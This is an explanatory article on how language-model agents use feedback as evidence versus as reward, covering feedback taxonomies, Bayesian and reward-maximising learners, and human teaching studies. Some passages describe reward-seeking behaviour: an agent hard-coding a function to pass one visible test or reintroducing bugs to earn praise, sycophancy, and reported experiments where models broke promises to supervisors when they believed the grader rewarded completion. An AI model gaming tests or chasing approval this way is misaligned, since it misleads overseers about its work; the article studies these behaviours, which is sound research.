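# Separating information from praise and blame in feedback to language-model agents

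## What does a piece of feedback contain?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, writing text or code, running tools and using the results to continue. Feedback is any message about the agent's output or behaviour that reaches the agent or its training process. It may come from a user, a test suite, another model or the agent itself. Much of it combines information with praise or blame. For example, "Bad work, the loop skips the last item" states a fact about a program and also condemns the program. To find out which part of such a message makes the agent improve, researchers have to change one part, hold the other fixed and observe what the agent does next.

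### One failed test, four messages

Suppose a coding agent writes a function, `total`, to add up a list of numbers, but the loop stops one item too early. A test runs the function on the list 1, 2, 3 and gets 3 instead of 6. The agent then receives one of four messages.

| Message | Wording | Verdict | Informational content | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Wrong." | Fail | Nothing beyond the verdict | Flat |
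| Test output | "`total([1, 2, 3])` returned 3, expected 6" | Unstated, easy to infer | One input, the actual result, the right result | Flat |
| Harsh critique | "Careless work, and it fails. The loop stops before the last item." | Fail | The place of the fault | Harsh |
| Kind critique | "Thanks for taking this on. It fails. The loop stops before the last item." | Fail | The place of the fault | Warm |

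Informational content is what a message conveys about the task, the attempt or the fix, apart from any approval or disapproval. Evaluative valence (valence for short) is the approval or disapproval a message expresses through a verdict, a score or its tone. A verdict is a bare judgement of an attempt, such as pass, fail, right or wrong. Tone is the warmth or harshness of the wording, which can vary while the verdict and informational content stay the same. A critique is feedback that names a fault or a merit.

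The two critiques in the table differ only in tone, which takes some care to achieve. If the kind one had included "nearly there", it would have given the agent an estimate of how far off it was, which is content. Holding the content fixed while changing the tone is workable in practice, though. In *Feedback as an Interface*, Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026) had a model reword critiques of translations as positive, neutral or negative, with instructions to preserve the score, the main issue and the recommendation.

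Test output is hard to separate from a verdict. It contains no word of disapproval, but an agent that reads "returned 3, expected 6" can infer that it failed, so deleting the word "wrong" does not remove the verdict. A bare verdict also carries some information, since it rules out one program. Education researchers faced the same difficulty. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1989 model in which Kulhavy and Stock split feedback into verification (right or wrong) and elaboration (everything else). They treated a lone "correct" or "incorrect" as a single bit, the smallest amount of information a message can carry.

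### Feedback in the prompt and feedback in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to a given text. Feedback can change them or leave them unchanged.

In the first case, the software around the model adds the failed attempt and the message to the prompt, then asks for another try. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a protocol for measuring how well models revise, defines the next attempt as a draw from π_θ(· | x, H_{t−1}), where x is the task, H_{t−1} is the record of earlier attempts with the feedback on each, and θ is the model's weights. H grows with each attempt, but the weights stay fixed, so the feedback has no effect after the episode ends unless a memory store carries the message over.

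The model can fail to use what is in H. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revised attempts with the feedback that preceded them. The revision satisfied none of the outstanding requests in 22% of cases, some in 34%, and all in 44%. Many revisions that satisfied every request still failed because the repair broke a requirement that the earlier attempt had met.

In the second case, the message or something derived from it is used to update θ, which changes the model's behaviour on every later task. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges the training methods by how much of the feedback's language they keep. Some methods keep the whole critique and train the model on it together with the task, the first answer and the corrected answer. Others use feedback only to decide which attempts enter the training data. Preference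 training keeps the least, reducing a comparison of two answers to a single number.

A pass/fail reward would turn all four messages about `total` into the same zero, losing the fact about the loop. A reward computed from the wording can still reflect the tone. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2021 experiment in which Sumers and others collected people's comments on a small game and used a sentiment classifier's output to improve the player's behaviour. Under such a scheme, "careless work" would presumably give the agent a lower reward than "thanks for taking this on", even for identical code.

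The same message can therefore be good for one use and poor for the other. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) reports an example from website generation with two base models. Critiques based on reading the code led to the highest task completion when the models revised a site directly. After fine-tuning (further training on the feedback), critiques from this source led to the lowest ratings, 982 and 974 Elo points, compared with 997 and 1003 for critiques from a computer-using agent. These gaps are small, since a 15-point lead on the usual Elo scale means winning about 52 comparisons in 100, and the paper does not draw a firm ranking from them. The result is still a reason to test separately whether a finding about prompts also holds for training.

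### Earlier ways of sorting feedback

Borges and colleagues drew on education research to classify feedback for language models. They distinguish four kinds of content: the state of the learner's attempt, the target answer, instructions for the next try, and background material. They also list ten dimensions of form, with valence and style as separate entries. Valence is positive when the feedback signals achievement and negative when it signals a need for improvement.

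Their illustrations concern a vague answer to a question about the European Parliament elections of June 2024:

- The neutral message asks for the number of countries, the parties with their ideologies, and whether the leading party could form a majority.
- The positive message praises the attempt and lists what it got right.
- One negative message complains that the answer is vague and incomplete, without instructions.
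- Another negative message spells out what is missing.
- A mixed message joins the praise to the complaint.

Borges and colleagues offered these messages as illustrations, and an experiment that used them would be hard to interpret. The positive message contains only merits and the negative ones only gaps, so an agent that revised better after blame might have done so because it learned what was missing. The neutral message and the negative one with instructions come closest to a matched pair because they call for much the same additions, but only the neutral message gives the number of countries, 27.

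The examples of style are better controlled. They repeat the same three requests in plain, informal, formal and very polite wording. But the "daring" version also calls the answer pitiful, so it changes valence as well as style. Borges and colleagues expected all ten dimensions to affect how models respond, but acknowledged that they had no experiments to confirm it.

LLF-Bench, which Cheng and colleagues released in December 2023, sorts feedback by what it is about. It is a set of eight families of simulated tasks, from poem writing to robot control, in which the agent learns from words alone. The environment also computes a numerical reward, but by convention the agent never sees it; the number serves only to score the agent. Experimenters can switch five kinds of feedback on and off. Applied to the faulty loop, they would look like this:

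| Kind of feedback in LLF-Bench | Example for `total` |
|---|---|
| Reward put into words | "Wrong." |
| Comment on a past action, positive | "Starting the sum at zero was right." |
| Comment on a past action, negative | "The loop stops before the last item." |
| Advice on a future action, positive | "Run the loop over the whole list." |
| Advice on a future action, negative | "Do not start the loop at the second item." |

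The positive and negative labels do not correspond to praise and blame. Advice against starting at the second item counts as negative because it names something to avoid, but it does not judge anything the agent has done. Comments on past actions combine judgement and content, because explaining why an action was undesirable also expresses disapproval of it. Cheng and colleagues class a parser's error messages as negative, and the test output from the running example would presumably count as negative too, despite its neutral tone. The scheme does not classify feedback by tone. The benchmark does paraphrase its messages, with roughly 4 to 20 templates for each kind, but this is to prevent agents from overfitting to one phrasing. An experimenter can therefore use LLF-Bench to test whether an explanation adds anything to a verdict, but not whether blame adds anything to the explanation.

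Later work also mixed information with praise and blame. In *Teaching Embodied Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Xi, He and colleagues (2024) kept the division, calling the two kinds of feedback "hindsight" and "foresight", and trained a decision transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a record of past states, rewards and actions. Across four simulated environments, training with both kinds of language raised average performance from 37.95% to 47.81%. But their hindsight messages included lines such as "Excellent, you are moving towards the goal!", which combine praise and fact, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gain. When GPT-4 reworded the templates in many ways, performance rose by another ten points, which is some evidence that wording matters in training even when nobody intends it to add content.

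### Why the parts need separating

An agent that does better after feedback has received more than facts. It has also had another attempt, which can improve its results without any feedback. A model that solves a task 30% of the time on each independent try will solve it within two tries 51% of the time (1 − 0.7²), provided that somebody stops it at the right answer. The verdict may also have helped by making the model recheck its answer, and the tone may have changed how much it rewrote.

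Yen and colleagues compared several of these ingredients on a benchmark of specialist questions, with a rubric of criteria for each answer. They took the criteria that a model's first answer failed and measured the share that its best later answer met, pooling five models with 30 tasks each. Models that started afresh without feedback met 36.5% of the failed criteria. They met 34.4% when shown their earlier answers and told that these had failed, 36.8% when given critiques from a model that had not seen the rubric, and 73.8% when the critic had seen it. In this test, critiques helped substantially only when the critic knew the rubric. An ordinary reviewer may not have that knowledge, so the last figure reflects the benefit of privileged information more than of critique in general.

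In programming, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more tasks within five attempts when it received a bare verdict after each failure than it did with five independent tries. For DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, the verdict changed the result by at most 3.3 points. Yen and colleagues attribute the difference to Sonnet's ability to work out on its own why its code failed. If they are right, a one-word verdict can prompt a strong model to work out the information that the feedback lacks, and the verdict's usefulness depends on the model that receives it.

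A model that receives a verdict usually also has its failed attempt in its context, while a model making a fresh try does not. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) separated the effect of the verdict from that of the failed attempt in small models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He recorded a failed action in the prompt, followed it with a failure message, a success message or a neutral acknowledgement, and measured how likely the model was to write the same action again. Among four candidate actions, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure message. The presence of the action's text accounted for 83% of the effect. Marking the action as a failure made little difference, and the direction of that difference varied between the two environments he tested.

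Stronger models may be less prone to copying their old attempts. In Yen and colleagues' coding runs, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted its failed program unchanged in 48% of revisions and DeepSeek V3.2 in 6%, while Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did. Still, researchers who compare "verdict" with "no feedback" and ignore the old attempt can mistake an effect of the copied text for an effect of the verdict.

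The other reason to separate the parts is that an agent trying to learn about its task and an agent seeking approval can respond differently to the same feedback. If reviewers approve of all good code and nothing else, both agents will write the same corrected loop. But if the loop was already right and the reviewer misread it, an agent that treats the critique as evidence can check it against the test output and keep the loop, while an agent seeking approval has reason to change the loop because the reviewer wants it changed. If approval depends on a single visible test, the approval-seeking agent could also make `total` return 6 for the list 1, 2, 3 and leave the loop broken for every other list.

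Tayal and colleagues warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to follow them even when they are incorrect. They also warn that mistaken feedback given in good faith can produce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user against the evidence. Such obedience does not by itself show that an agent is seeking approval, since an agent that merely overrated the reviewer's competence would also break a working loop on the reviewer's mistaken advice.

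## How would using feedback as evidence differ from using it as reward?

An agent that seeks approval and an agent that overrates its reviewer can both follow mistaken advice and break a working loop. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs definitions precise enough to predict different behaviour in some other situation.

### Two definitions

Let z be a possible fact about the task, such as "the loop stops one item early". Let a be the agent's attempt and m the message that comes back. An agent uses feedback as evidence if it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule,

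P(z | a, m) ∝ P(m | z, a) · P(z),

and then does whatever best completes the task, given the revised beliefs. P(z) is the probability it gave to z beforehand, and the sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(m | z, a) is the agent's model of the evaluator: how likely this evaluator would be to send this message about this attempt if z were true. A reviewer who complains only about faulty loops is much likelier to complain when z is true, so the complaint shifts the agent's belief a long way. If the reviewer complains about everything, the complaint is equally likely either way and the belief stays where it was.

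An agent uses feedback as reward if it chooses the action with the highest expected approval,

a* = argmaxₐ E[v(m₁) + γ·v(m₂) + γ²·v(m₃) + … | a],

where v(m) scores the approval in a message and γ, a number from 0 to 1, discounts approval that comes later. The task fact z does not appear in this formula. It matters to the agent only where it affects what the evaluator will approve.

An agent that uses feedback as reward still needs beliefs about what the reviewer likes so that it can predict approval. It may reason about this very carefully, so careful inference from feedback doesn't show that an agent is using it as evidence. An agent that uses feedback as evidence will behave differently from one that uses it as reward when both believe the reviewer is wrong.

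The simplest model of an evaluator is a single number, the probability C that each of its labels is correct. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes a method that uses this model, called policy shaping, which Griffith and others published in 2013. A trainer labels the agent's actions "right" or "wrong". If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is the best one is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ). Each "right" label raises this probability if C is above one half, lowers it if C is below one half, and has no effect if C is exactly one half.

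### Three meanings of "reward"

In training, reward is a number the algorithm uses to update the model's weights, making an output more or less likely in future. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) stresses that a model can reliably do what earns reward without representing reward at all. Such training could even produce a model that uses feedback well as evidence. If reading error messages carefully leads to working code, and working code earns reward, the updates will strengthen careful reading.

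An agent can also pursue approval as a goal within a prompt, while its weights stay fixed. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They include both models that value approval for its own sake and models that seek it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification, because the two behave alike as long as a grader is present.

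People sometimes also speak of reward when a model merely reacts to tone. After a scolding, a model might write a shorter or more apologetic answer because people do so in the text it learned from. It can do this without any belief about the task or any prediction of approval. An agent that uses feedback as evidence could also react to tone, if the reviewer is harsh only about serious faults. A change in behaviour after harsh wording is therefore weak evidence about how the agent uses feedback.

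In the formula for a*, approval is a goal. Weight updates need separate predictions because a learner can acquire a habit from praise without ever expecting more praise.

### Observations that fit both

Most of an agent's behavior in ordinary use, such as correcting faulty work or following a mistaken critique, is consistent with using feedback either as evidence or as reward. Simple tasks make the two even harder to tell apart. If the learner only has to pick one action, such as pressing a particular lever, praise for that action leads to the same choice whether it works as an incentive or as a signal.

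For some tasks, no experiment could separate using feedback as evidence from using it as reward. If the job is to write a wedding toast that a client likes, the client's approval is itself the fact the agent has to learn.

Changing what the evaluator likes and seeing whether the agent follows is not a sufficient test either. In preliminary experiments, Højmark and colleagues gave models a belief about one party's preferred coding style and found that the models adopted the style almost regardless of whose preference it was. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must endorse European law, and used the style. Similarly, an agent that cares only about its user might infer that the user wants whatever the grader rewards.

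In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then got a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The model was a late checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. It broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

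A second experiment tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on neutral matters of coding style. The unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

These results are good evidence that approval can become a goal for a language model, and that training can strengthen the goal. They are weaker evidence about ordinary feedback, because the models acquired their beliefs about the grader through fine-tuning, not from a reviewer's messages, and the o3 checkpoints are not the model that OpenAI released.

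### Four situations that separate them

The definitions give different predictions once approval and success at the task come apart.

| Situation | Evidence user | Reward user |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows that the evaluator's labels are inverted | Reads "right" as "wrong", does the task correctly and collects blame | Gives the wrong answers that earn praise |
| The agent knows that praise is random | Leaves its answer as it was | Has no reason to prefer one answer, but seeks more occasions for praise |
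| Praise is available without doing the task | Does the task | Takes the praise |
| The agent learns that feedback has ended for good | Goes on applying what it learned | Loses its reason to apply it |

Robot-learning researchers have made the prediction about inverted labels for some time. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) tested policy shaping on a small Pac-Man game with simulated trainers of varying accuracy. The paper points out that a trainer who is always wrong helps as much as one who is always right, provided the learner knows the trainer is always wrong. When the learner instead assumed that every trainer was right 80% of the time, it performed much worse. Knowing about the inversion also matters in experiments on language models, because a model that uses feedback as evidence but has not detected the inversion will follow the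 labels to wrong answers, just as a model that uses feedback as reward would.

Random praise affects an agent differently depending on whether reward is a goal it plans for or a signal that updates its weights. An agent that plans for approval and knows that its answers don't affect the praise has nothing to gain by changing them. It gains only by submitting more often, if each submission is another chance of praise. A learner whose weights change after each message can still drift, because the update strengthens whatever behaviour came before the praise. Psychologists have seen something similar in animals, which may keep repeating an irrelevant movement that once coincided with food. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes a 2011 system by Pilarski and others that used a trainer's scores of +0.5 and −0.5 directly as reward. The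 system learned useful behaviour from consistent feedback and did worse when the feedback became inconsistent.

A test in which feedback stops needs two precautions. First, the experimenter has to announce that feedback is over and that this has nothing to do with the quality of the work. Some trainers use silence as feedback, and Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed learning algorithms to account for this. An agent that uses feedback as evidence and knows such a trainer would draw conclusions from the silence. Second, the agent must have learned within the prompt. Habits stored in the weights persist after rewards stop, at least until something else changes the weights, so their persistence wouldn't show whether the agent had used feedback as evidence or as reward.

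### Praise for every step forward

A learner can earn praise without completing its task, as in an example that goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. Suppose the learner's task is to go through a door three steps away, which ends the exercise. A teacher gives +1 for each step towards the door, including the last, and −0.5 for each step back.

A learner that walks straight in collects a reward of 3. But one step forward and one step back yield +1 − 0.5 = +0.5 and leave the learner where it started, so it can repeat the loop indefinitely. Such a loop is called a positive reward cycle. A time limit does not remove the problem, because with nine steps a reward maximiser can make three loops and then walk in, for a total of 4.5.

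The learner stops looping if it discounts future reward heavily enough. On the last tile before the door, going through is worth 1, while stepping back and forth forever is worth (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when the discount factor γ is above about 0.82. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 2.1, so the learner paces in front of the door indefinitely, but at γ = 0.8 the loop is worth only 0.83, so the learner goes in.

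A learner that uses feedback as evidence takes the same numbers as directions, reading +1 as "forward is right here" and −0.5 as "back is wrong here". Once it has a label for each tile, it infers that the teacher most likely wants it to go forward everywhere, and it reaches the door in three steps. It has no reason to repeat the cycle because it never adds up the numbers.

A coding agent could face the same incentives. If a reviewer praises the agent for every bug it fixes and only mildly criticises it for every bug it introduces, an approval-seeking agent gains by putting the bug back into `total` and fixing it again.

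The test is better at identifying reward users than evidence users. A learner that keeps circling is probably adding up future approval. One that reaches the door may be using feedback as evidence, but it may also be a reward user with a short horizon, which considers only the praise for its next step. Inverting the labels and telling the learner about the change would identify the short-horizon reward user, because it would still follow the praise, which now leads away from the door.

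### Which kind of learner do people teach?

A teacher who expects a pupil to maximise reward should avoid creating positive cycles. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), Ho, Cushman and colleagues used this to find out what human teachers assume about their pupils. Participants recruited online trained a virtual dog on a three-by-three grid of tiles. The dog had to walk four steps from the bottom left corner, up the left side and along the top, to a house in the top right corner. A garden it was not supposed to enter covered the other four tiles. Participants responded to each move on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

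In the first experiment, 39 participants judged 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and 36 of the participants gave feedback that contained at least one positive cycle. A six-step tour up the path, down through the garden and back to the start earned an average of +1.20. Ho and colleagues then tested another 80 people, half using a scale with only physical rewards and punishments and half using one with only praise and scolding. The wording made little difference, as 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second produced positive cycles.

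The participants taught in different ways, though. Fifteen rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, while another 16 rewarded any move onto a permitted tile, even in the wrong direction. Both patterns create cycles, but an agent that treats feedback as evidence would misinterpret the feedback if it expected one pattern and received the other.

People might create cycles early on and remove them as the pupil improves. To test this, Ho and colleagues programmed a single dog to improve over several days whatever the participant did, and had it walk the six-step tour near the end. After two perfect days, the tour still earned +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, it earned +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Rewards for the individual steps had shrunk but were still positive.

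In the last set of experiments, participants taught a pupil that learned from their feedback. Each of the three versions had 180 participants and six learning algorithms. Four algorithms maximised reward, and two used Bayes' rule to infer the behaviour the teacher intended. In the first version, where the pupil was a dog, participants taught all the learners to stay on the path, but only the Bayesian ones reliably learned to enter the house. The reward maximisers stayed on the path, where they kept receiving praise. Participants did not respond by reducing the rewards for intermediate steps, and they gave slightly more to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting those rewards. The Bayesian learners still did better when the dog stopped making random moves and when a small boy replaced it.

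Simulated teachers could train all six algorithms by rewarding only the final step and punishing mistakes, so the failure was not inevitable. Human teachers did not teach that way. In a related result, *Punishment* reports that people expect a punishment that conveys a message without imposing a loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss.

The experiments imply fairly strongly that an agent that adds up human praise and maximises the total is using praise in a way people usually do not intend. However, the experiments concern teachers and do not establish how real pupils use praise. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that praise is not an arbitrary signal. If it were, people could as easily use shocks for "correct" and treats for "incorrect", which seems unlikely. Praise probably works as a sign of correctness partly because it is pleasant to receive, so in people its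 use as evidence is tied to its use as reward.

### Praise relative to past behaviour

Even a teacher who means praise as a message may not mean "this action is correct". In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), participants gave a similar virtual dog feedback from −50 to 50 after hearing that it was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The first step of that route received an average of +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. Participants praised or blamed the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

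MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the advantage function, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a in situation s and then acting as usual, and V(s) is the long-run value of acting as usual from the start. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the learner nearly always picks the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 1 = +1 and deserves praise, but once the learner nearly always picks the best, the middle one has an advantage of about 2 − 3 = −1 and deserves blame. As the best action becomes routine, its advantage fades to zero, and so does the praise for it.

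The model fits the experiment only roughly. Under the model, a dog that had always taken the roundabout route should have received about zero for taking it again, but it received −18.3. The participants seem to have judged both the change in behaviour and the behaviour itself.

The algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), puts the feedback straight into the weight update:

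Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Here θ is the learner's parameters, π(s, a) is its probability of choosing action a in situation s, α sets the size of the update and f is the trainer's feedback. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. COACH has no beliefs about the trainer and does not plan how to obtain praise, so feedback acts as reward in training without becoming a goal. Because COACH treats f as a comparison with its current behaviour, not as a quantity to accumulate, it should also reach the door in the example above.

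A co-author of the paper used COACH to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. With an older method, TAMER, the robot learned only the three simpler ones. TAMER treats each piece of feedback as a sample of how much reward an action is worth, so praise can discourage the behaviour it was meant to encourage. The trainer taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many rewards in quick succession, and later gave it a single reward for staying still. The robot then began to move, because the single reward was below TAMER's estimate for staying still and so lowered that estimate.

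Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on poor behaviour under three kinds of feedback, including the advantage-based kind it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges under all three. Neither version would handle an inverted trainer, because the update doesn't represent whether the trainer is reliable.

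### Turning the sentiment of a comment into evidence

The feedback in these studies was a number or a position on a slider. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) used free text. In its game, one person drove a robot to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10, but couldn't see the values. A teacher who could see them sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. The researchers recorded 104 pairs of people, then built artificial learners to replace the driver.

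Their learners model an action's value as a weighted sum of its features, w·φ, where φ lists the features (pink square, blue circle and so on) and w holds the teacher's hidden preferences. A standard sentiment classifier gives each comment a score, ζ, which the learner treats as a noisy measurement of those preferences. Formally, ζ ~ N(f·w, σ²), a bell curve centred on f·w, where f marks the features the comment is about. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to update its probability distribution over w.

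The choice of f depends on the kind of comment:

| Comment | Sentiment score | What the learner takes it to be about |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a good move" | −10 | Everything collected in the last round |
| "Top left would have been better" | +17 | The objects in the top left corner |
| "I think Yellow is bad" | −16 | Yellow objects |

The second comment is a complaint about what the learner did, but its score is positive. An agent that used sentiment as reward would treat the comment as praise and become more likely to repeat the mistake. Sumers and colleagues' learner attaches the positive score to the top left corner, and so draws the right conclusion. The third comment has a strongly negative score but contains no blame.

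With live human teachers, the best of the artificial learners averaged 42.8% of the maximum score over ten rounds, compared with 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their scores. In a separate test on recorded messages, this learner reached 50.4% when it received only evaluative comments such as "good job", and 58.2% when it received only descriptions of which objects were valuable. Bare approval was useful as evidence, but less so than description, likely because "good job" spreads the credit over everything the learner picked up, while a description identifies the feature that mattered.

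These small systems predated large language models, and their model of the teacher was crude. They gave every comment the same noise level σ² and did not adjust for how warm a teacher usually was. The learner would have formed different beliefs about the objects from a gushing teacher than from a curt one, even after identical play, because it could not tell a difference in the teachers' manner from a difference in the objects' value.

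## Can praise or blame be free of information?

If Sumers and colleagues' learner had had a record of how freely each teacher praised, it could have discounted praise from a teacher who praised freely and ignored praise from one who praised everything highly. How much praise reveals about a piece of work therefore depends on the evaluator's habits and on what the learner knows about those habits. Sometimes it reveals nothing about the work.

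### The independence condition

Let Q be the quality of an answer, M the evaluator's message, and K everything the learner already knows, including what it knows about the evaluator. The message carries no information about quality only if

P(M | Q, K) = P(M | K).

Given what the learner knows, the evaluator must be just as likely to send the message about a bad answer as about a good one. Equivalently, the conditional mutual information, I(Q; M | K), must be zero. This quantity is the average number of bits by which the evaluator's messages reduce the learner's uncertainty about quality.

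Suppose the learner thinks there is a 0.5 probability that its answer is right, and the evaluator always either praises or blames. Three evaluators with different habits would have these effects:

| Evaluator | Praises right answers | Praises wrong answers | Belief after praise | Belief after blame | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.30 bits |
| Indiscriminate | 90% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
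| Contrary | 10% | 70% | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.30 bits |

The first row's figures follow from a set of 50 right answers and 50 wrong ones. The selective evaluator praises 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, so 45 of the 60 praised answers are right, or 0.75. Of the 40 blamed answers, 5 are right, or 0.125. Blame moves the belief further than praise does because this evaluator uses it less often.

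The indiscriminate evaluator blames one answer in ten, but it blames right answers as often as wrong ones, so neither its praise nor its blame carries any information about whether an answer is right. The contrary evaluator's praise makes an answer less likely to be right. Averaged over praise and blame, its messages are still exactly as informative as the selective evaluator's, provided the learner knows which evaluator it has. A learner that mistook the contrary evaluator for the selective one would be 75% confident in a praised answer that had only a 12.5% chance of being right.

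The condition has to mention the learner's knowledge because the same message can inform one learner but not another. For example, an evaluator might toss a coin for each answer, praising right answers and blaming wrong ones on heads, and doing the reverse on tails. After her praise, a learner that can't see the coin still has a probability of 0.5 that its answer was right, but a learner that can see the coin knows whether it was. Knowing more can also make praise uninformative. A selective evaluator's praise is useful to a learner that is unsure of its answer, but gives no information about the answer to one that has already proved it correct.

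### Random praise and known results

An experimenter who wants to give praise or blame without information could assign it at random and tell the agent so. For example, she could toss a coin after each answer and write "Great work" on heads and "Poor work" on tails. If the agent believes her, it learns nothing about its answers from either phrase.

If the evaluator hides the fact that a coin chooses her phrases, they still have no connection with quality, but an agent that thinks she praises selectively will raise its confidence from 0.5 to 0.75 after praise. That agent is treating the praise as evidence because it is mistaken about how she chooses it. Random praise therefore shows how an agent responds to approval alone only if the agent believes the praise is random. The phrases must also contain nothing except praise or blame. If heads produces "Great, the loop now reaches the last item",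 the agent still receives a claim about the loop that it can check.

Praise for a result that the learner has already verified is harder to make free of information, because the learner can still learn about the evaluator from it. Suppose the learner thinks its reviewer is equally likely to be the selective or the indiscriminate evaluator in the table. It knows that its program crashes, and the reviewer praises it anyway. A selective reviewer would do this 30% of the time and an indiscriminate one 90% of the time, so the probability that the reviewer is selective falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

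This affects how the learner should treat later feedback. When the reviewer next praises an answer that the learner can't check, the learner's confidence in that answer should rise from 0.5 to only about 0.55. If the reviewer had blamed the crashing program, the same praise would have raised it to about 0.71. So a verdict on a result the agent already knows can change what the agent does several rounds later, even if it cares only about the task.

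### Praise for everything

Children as young as four take an evaluator's record into account. Asaba, Hembacher and colleagues (2018), in *Young children use statistical evidence to infer the informativeness of praise*, showed adults and children two videos in which a boy asked a teacher which of his six tracings of shapes were good. Three of the tracings followed the lines and three clearly missed them. In one video, the teacher called all six great. In the other, a different teacher called the good ones great and the bad ones "okay", in a similarly positive tone.

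Each of the 80 children, aged four and five, made two tracings, which the experimenter put away in envelopes. Half of the children then heard that one teacher had called the first tracing great and the other teacher had called the second one great, and had to choose their best tracing. Of these, 72.5% chose the one that the selective teacher had praised. The other half had to say which teacher was trying to be nice, and 82.5% named the one who praised everything. Among 86 adults, who answered both questions about another child's hidden tracings, the figures were 87.2% and 93.0%. The indiscriminate praise was of little use for judging the work, but participants could infer something about the teacher's aims from it.

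The selective teacher also praised less often, and participants might have trusted that teacher for this reason alone. To rule this out, Asaba and colleagues replaced the indiscriminate teacher with one who called only the bad tracings great, much like the contrary evaluator in the table. Each teacher now praised three of the six tracings, and 75% of 24 four-year-olds and 90.1% of 91 adults still sided with the teacher whose praise matched the quality.

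It is unclear whether participants treated the contrary teacher's praise as bad news or merely ignored it, because both would have led to the same choice. The experiments also compared praise with a lukewarm remark and never used blame.

Participants could judge the teachers because they could see which of the boy's tracings were good. Without such a check, people may rely more on a speaker's manner. Asaba and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which preschoolers believed nice informants about things the informants could not have seen.

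Praising everything can reveal an evaluator's standards as well as her aims. If a reviewer praises every program that runs, however slowly, the agent has reason to think the reviewer doesn't require speed. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review of the psychological research, argues against defining praise purely as verbal reinforcement. It lists conveying attainable standards and expectations as one of the things that make sincere praise helpful.

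### Praise that implies low ability

Praise can even make the person who receives it seem less able. In a scenario that goes back to a 1979 paper by Meyer and others, two students pass an easy test and the teacher praises only student A. Both then fail a difficult test and the teacher blames only student B. When people are asked how able the teacher thinks each student is, many say she thinks B is more able.

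Everyone in the story knows the test results, so the praise and blame add nothing about them, but they do reveal something about what the teacher believed beforehand. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, describe several explanations. According to the attribution model, people assume that teachers praise effort and blame the lack of it. They then infer that if A needed more effort than B to get the same result, A must be less able.

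Hofer challenged this explanation in 1985 by telling participants that both students had made the same effort, but the effect persisted. He proposed that teachers praise results that exceed their expectations and blame results that fall short of them. Both students got the same result, so praising only A suggests that the teacher expected less of A. The human trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment behaved somewhat like Hofer's teachers when they praised or blamed the same step depending on how the virtual dog had behaved before.

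The inference is common but far from universal. A 2004 analysis by Binser and Försterling found that an average of 64% of participants made it, with large differences between studies. Kaspar and Stelz gave the scenario to 141 people aged 11 to 96. About 43% thought the teacher rated the blamed student as more able, while about 47% thought the opposite.

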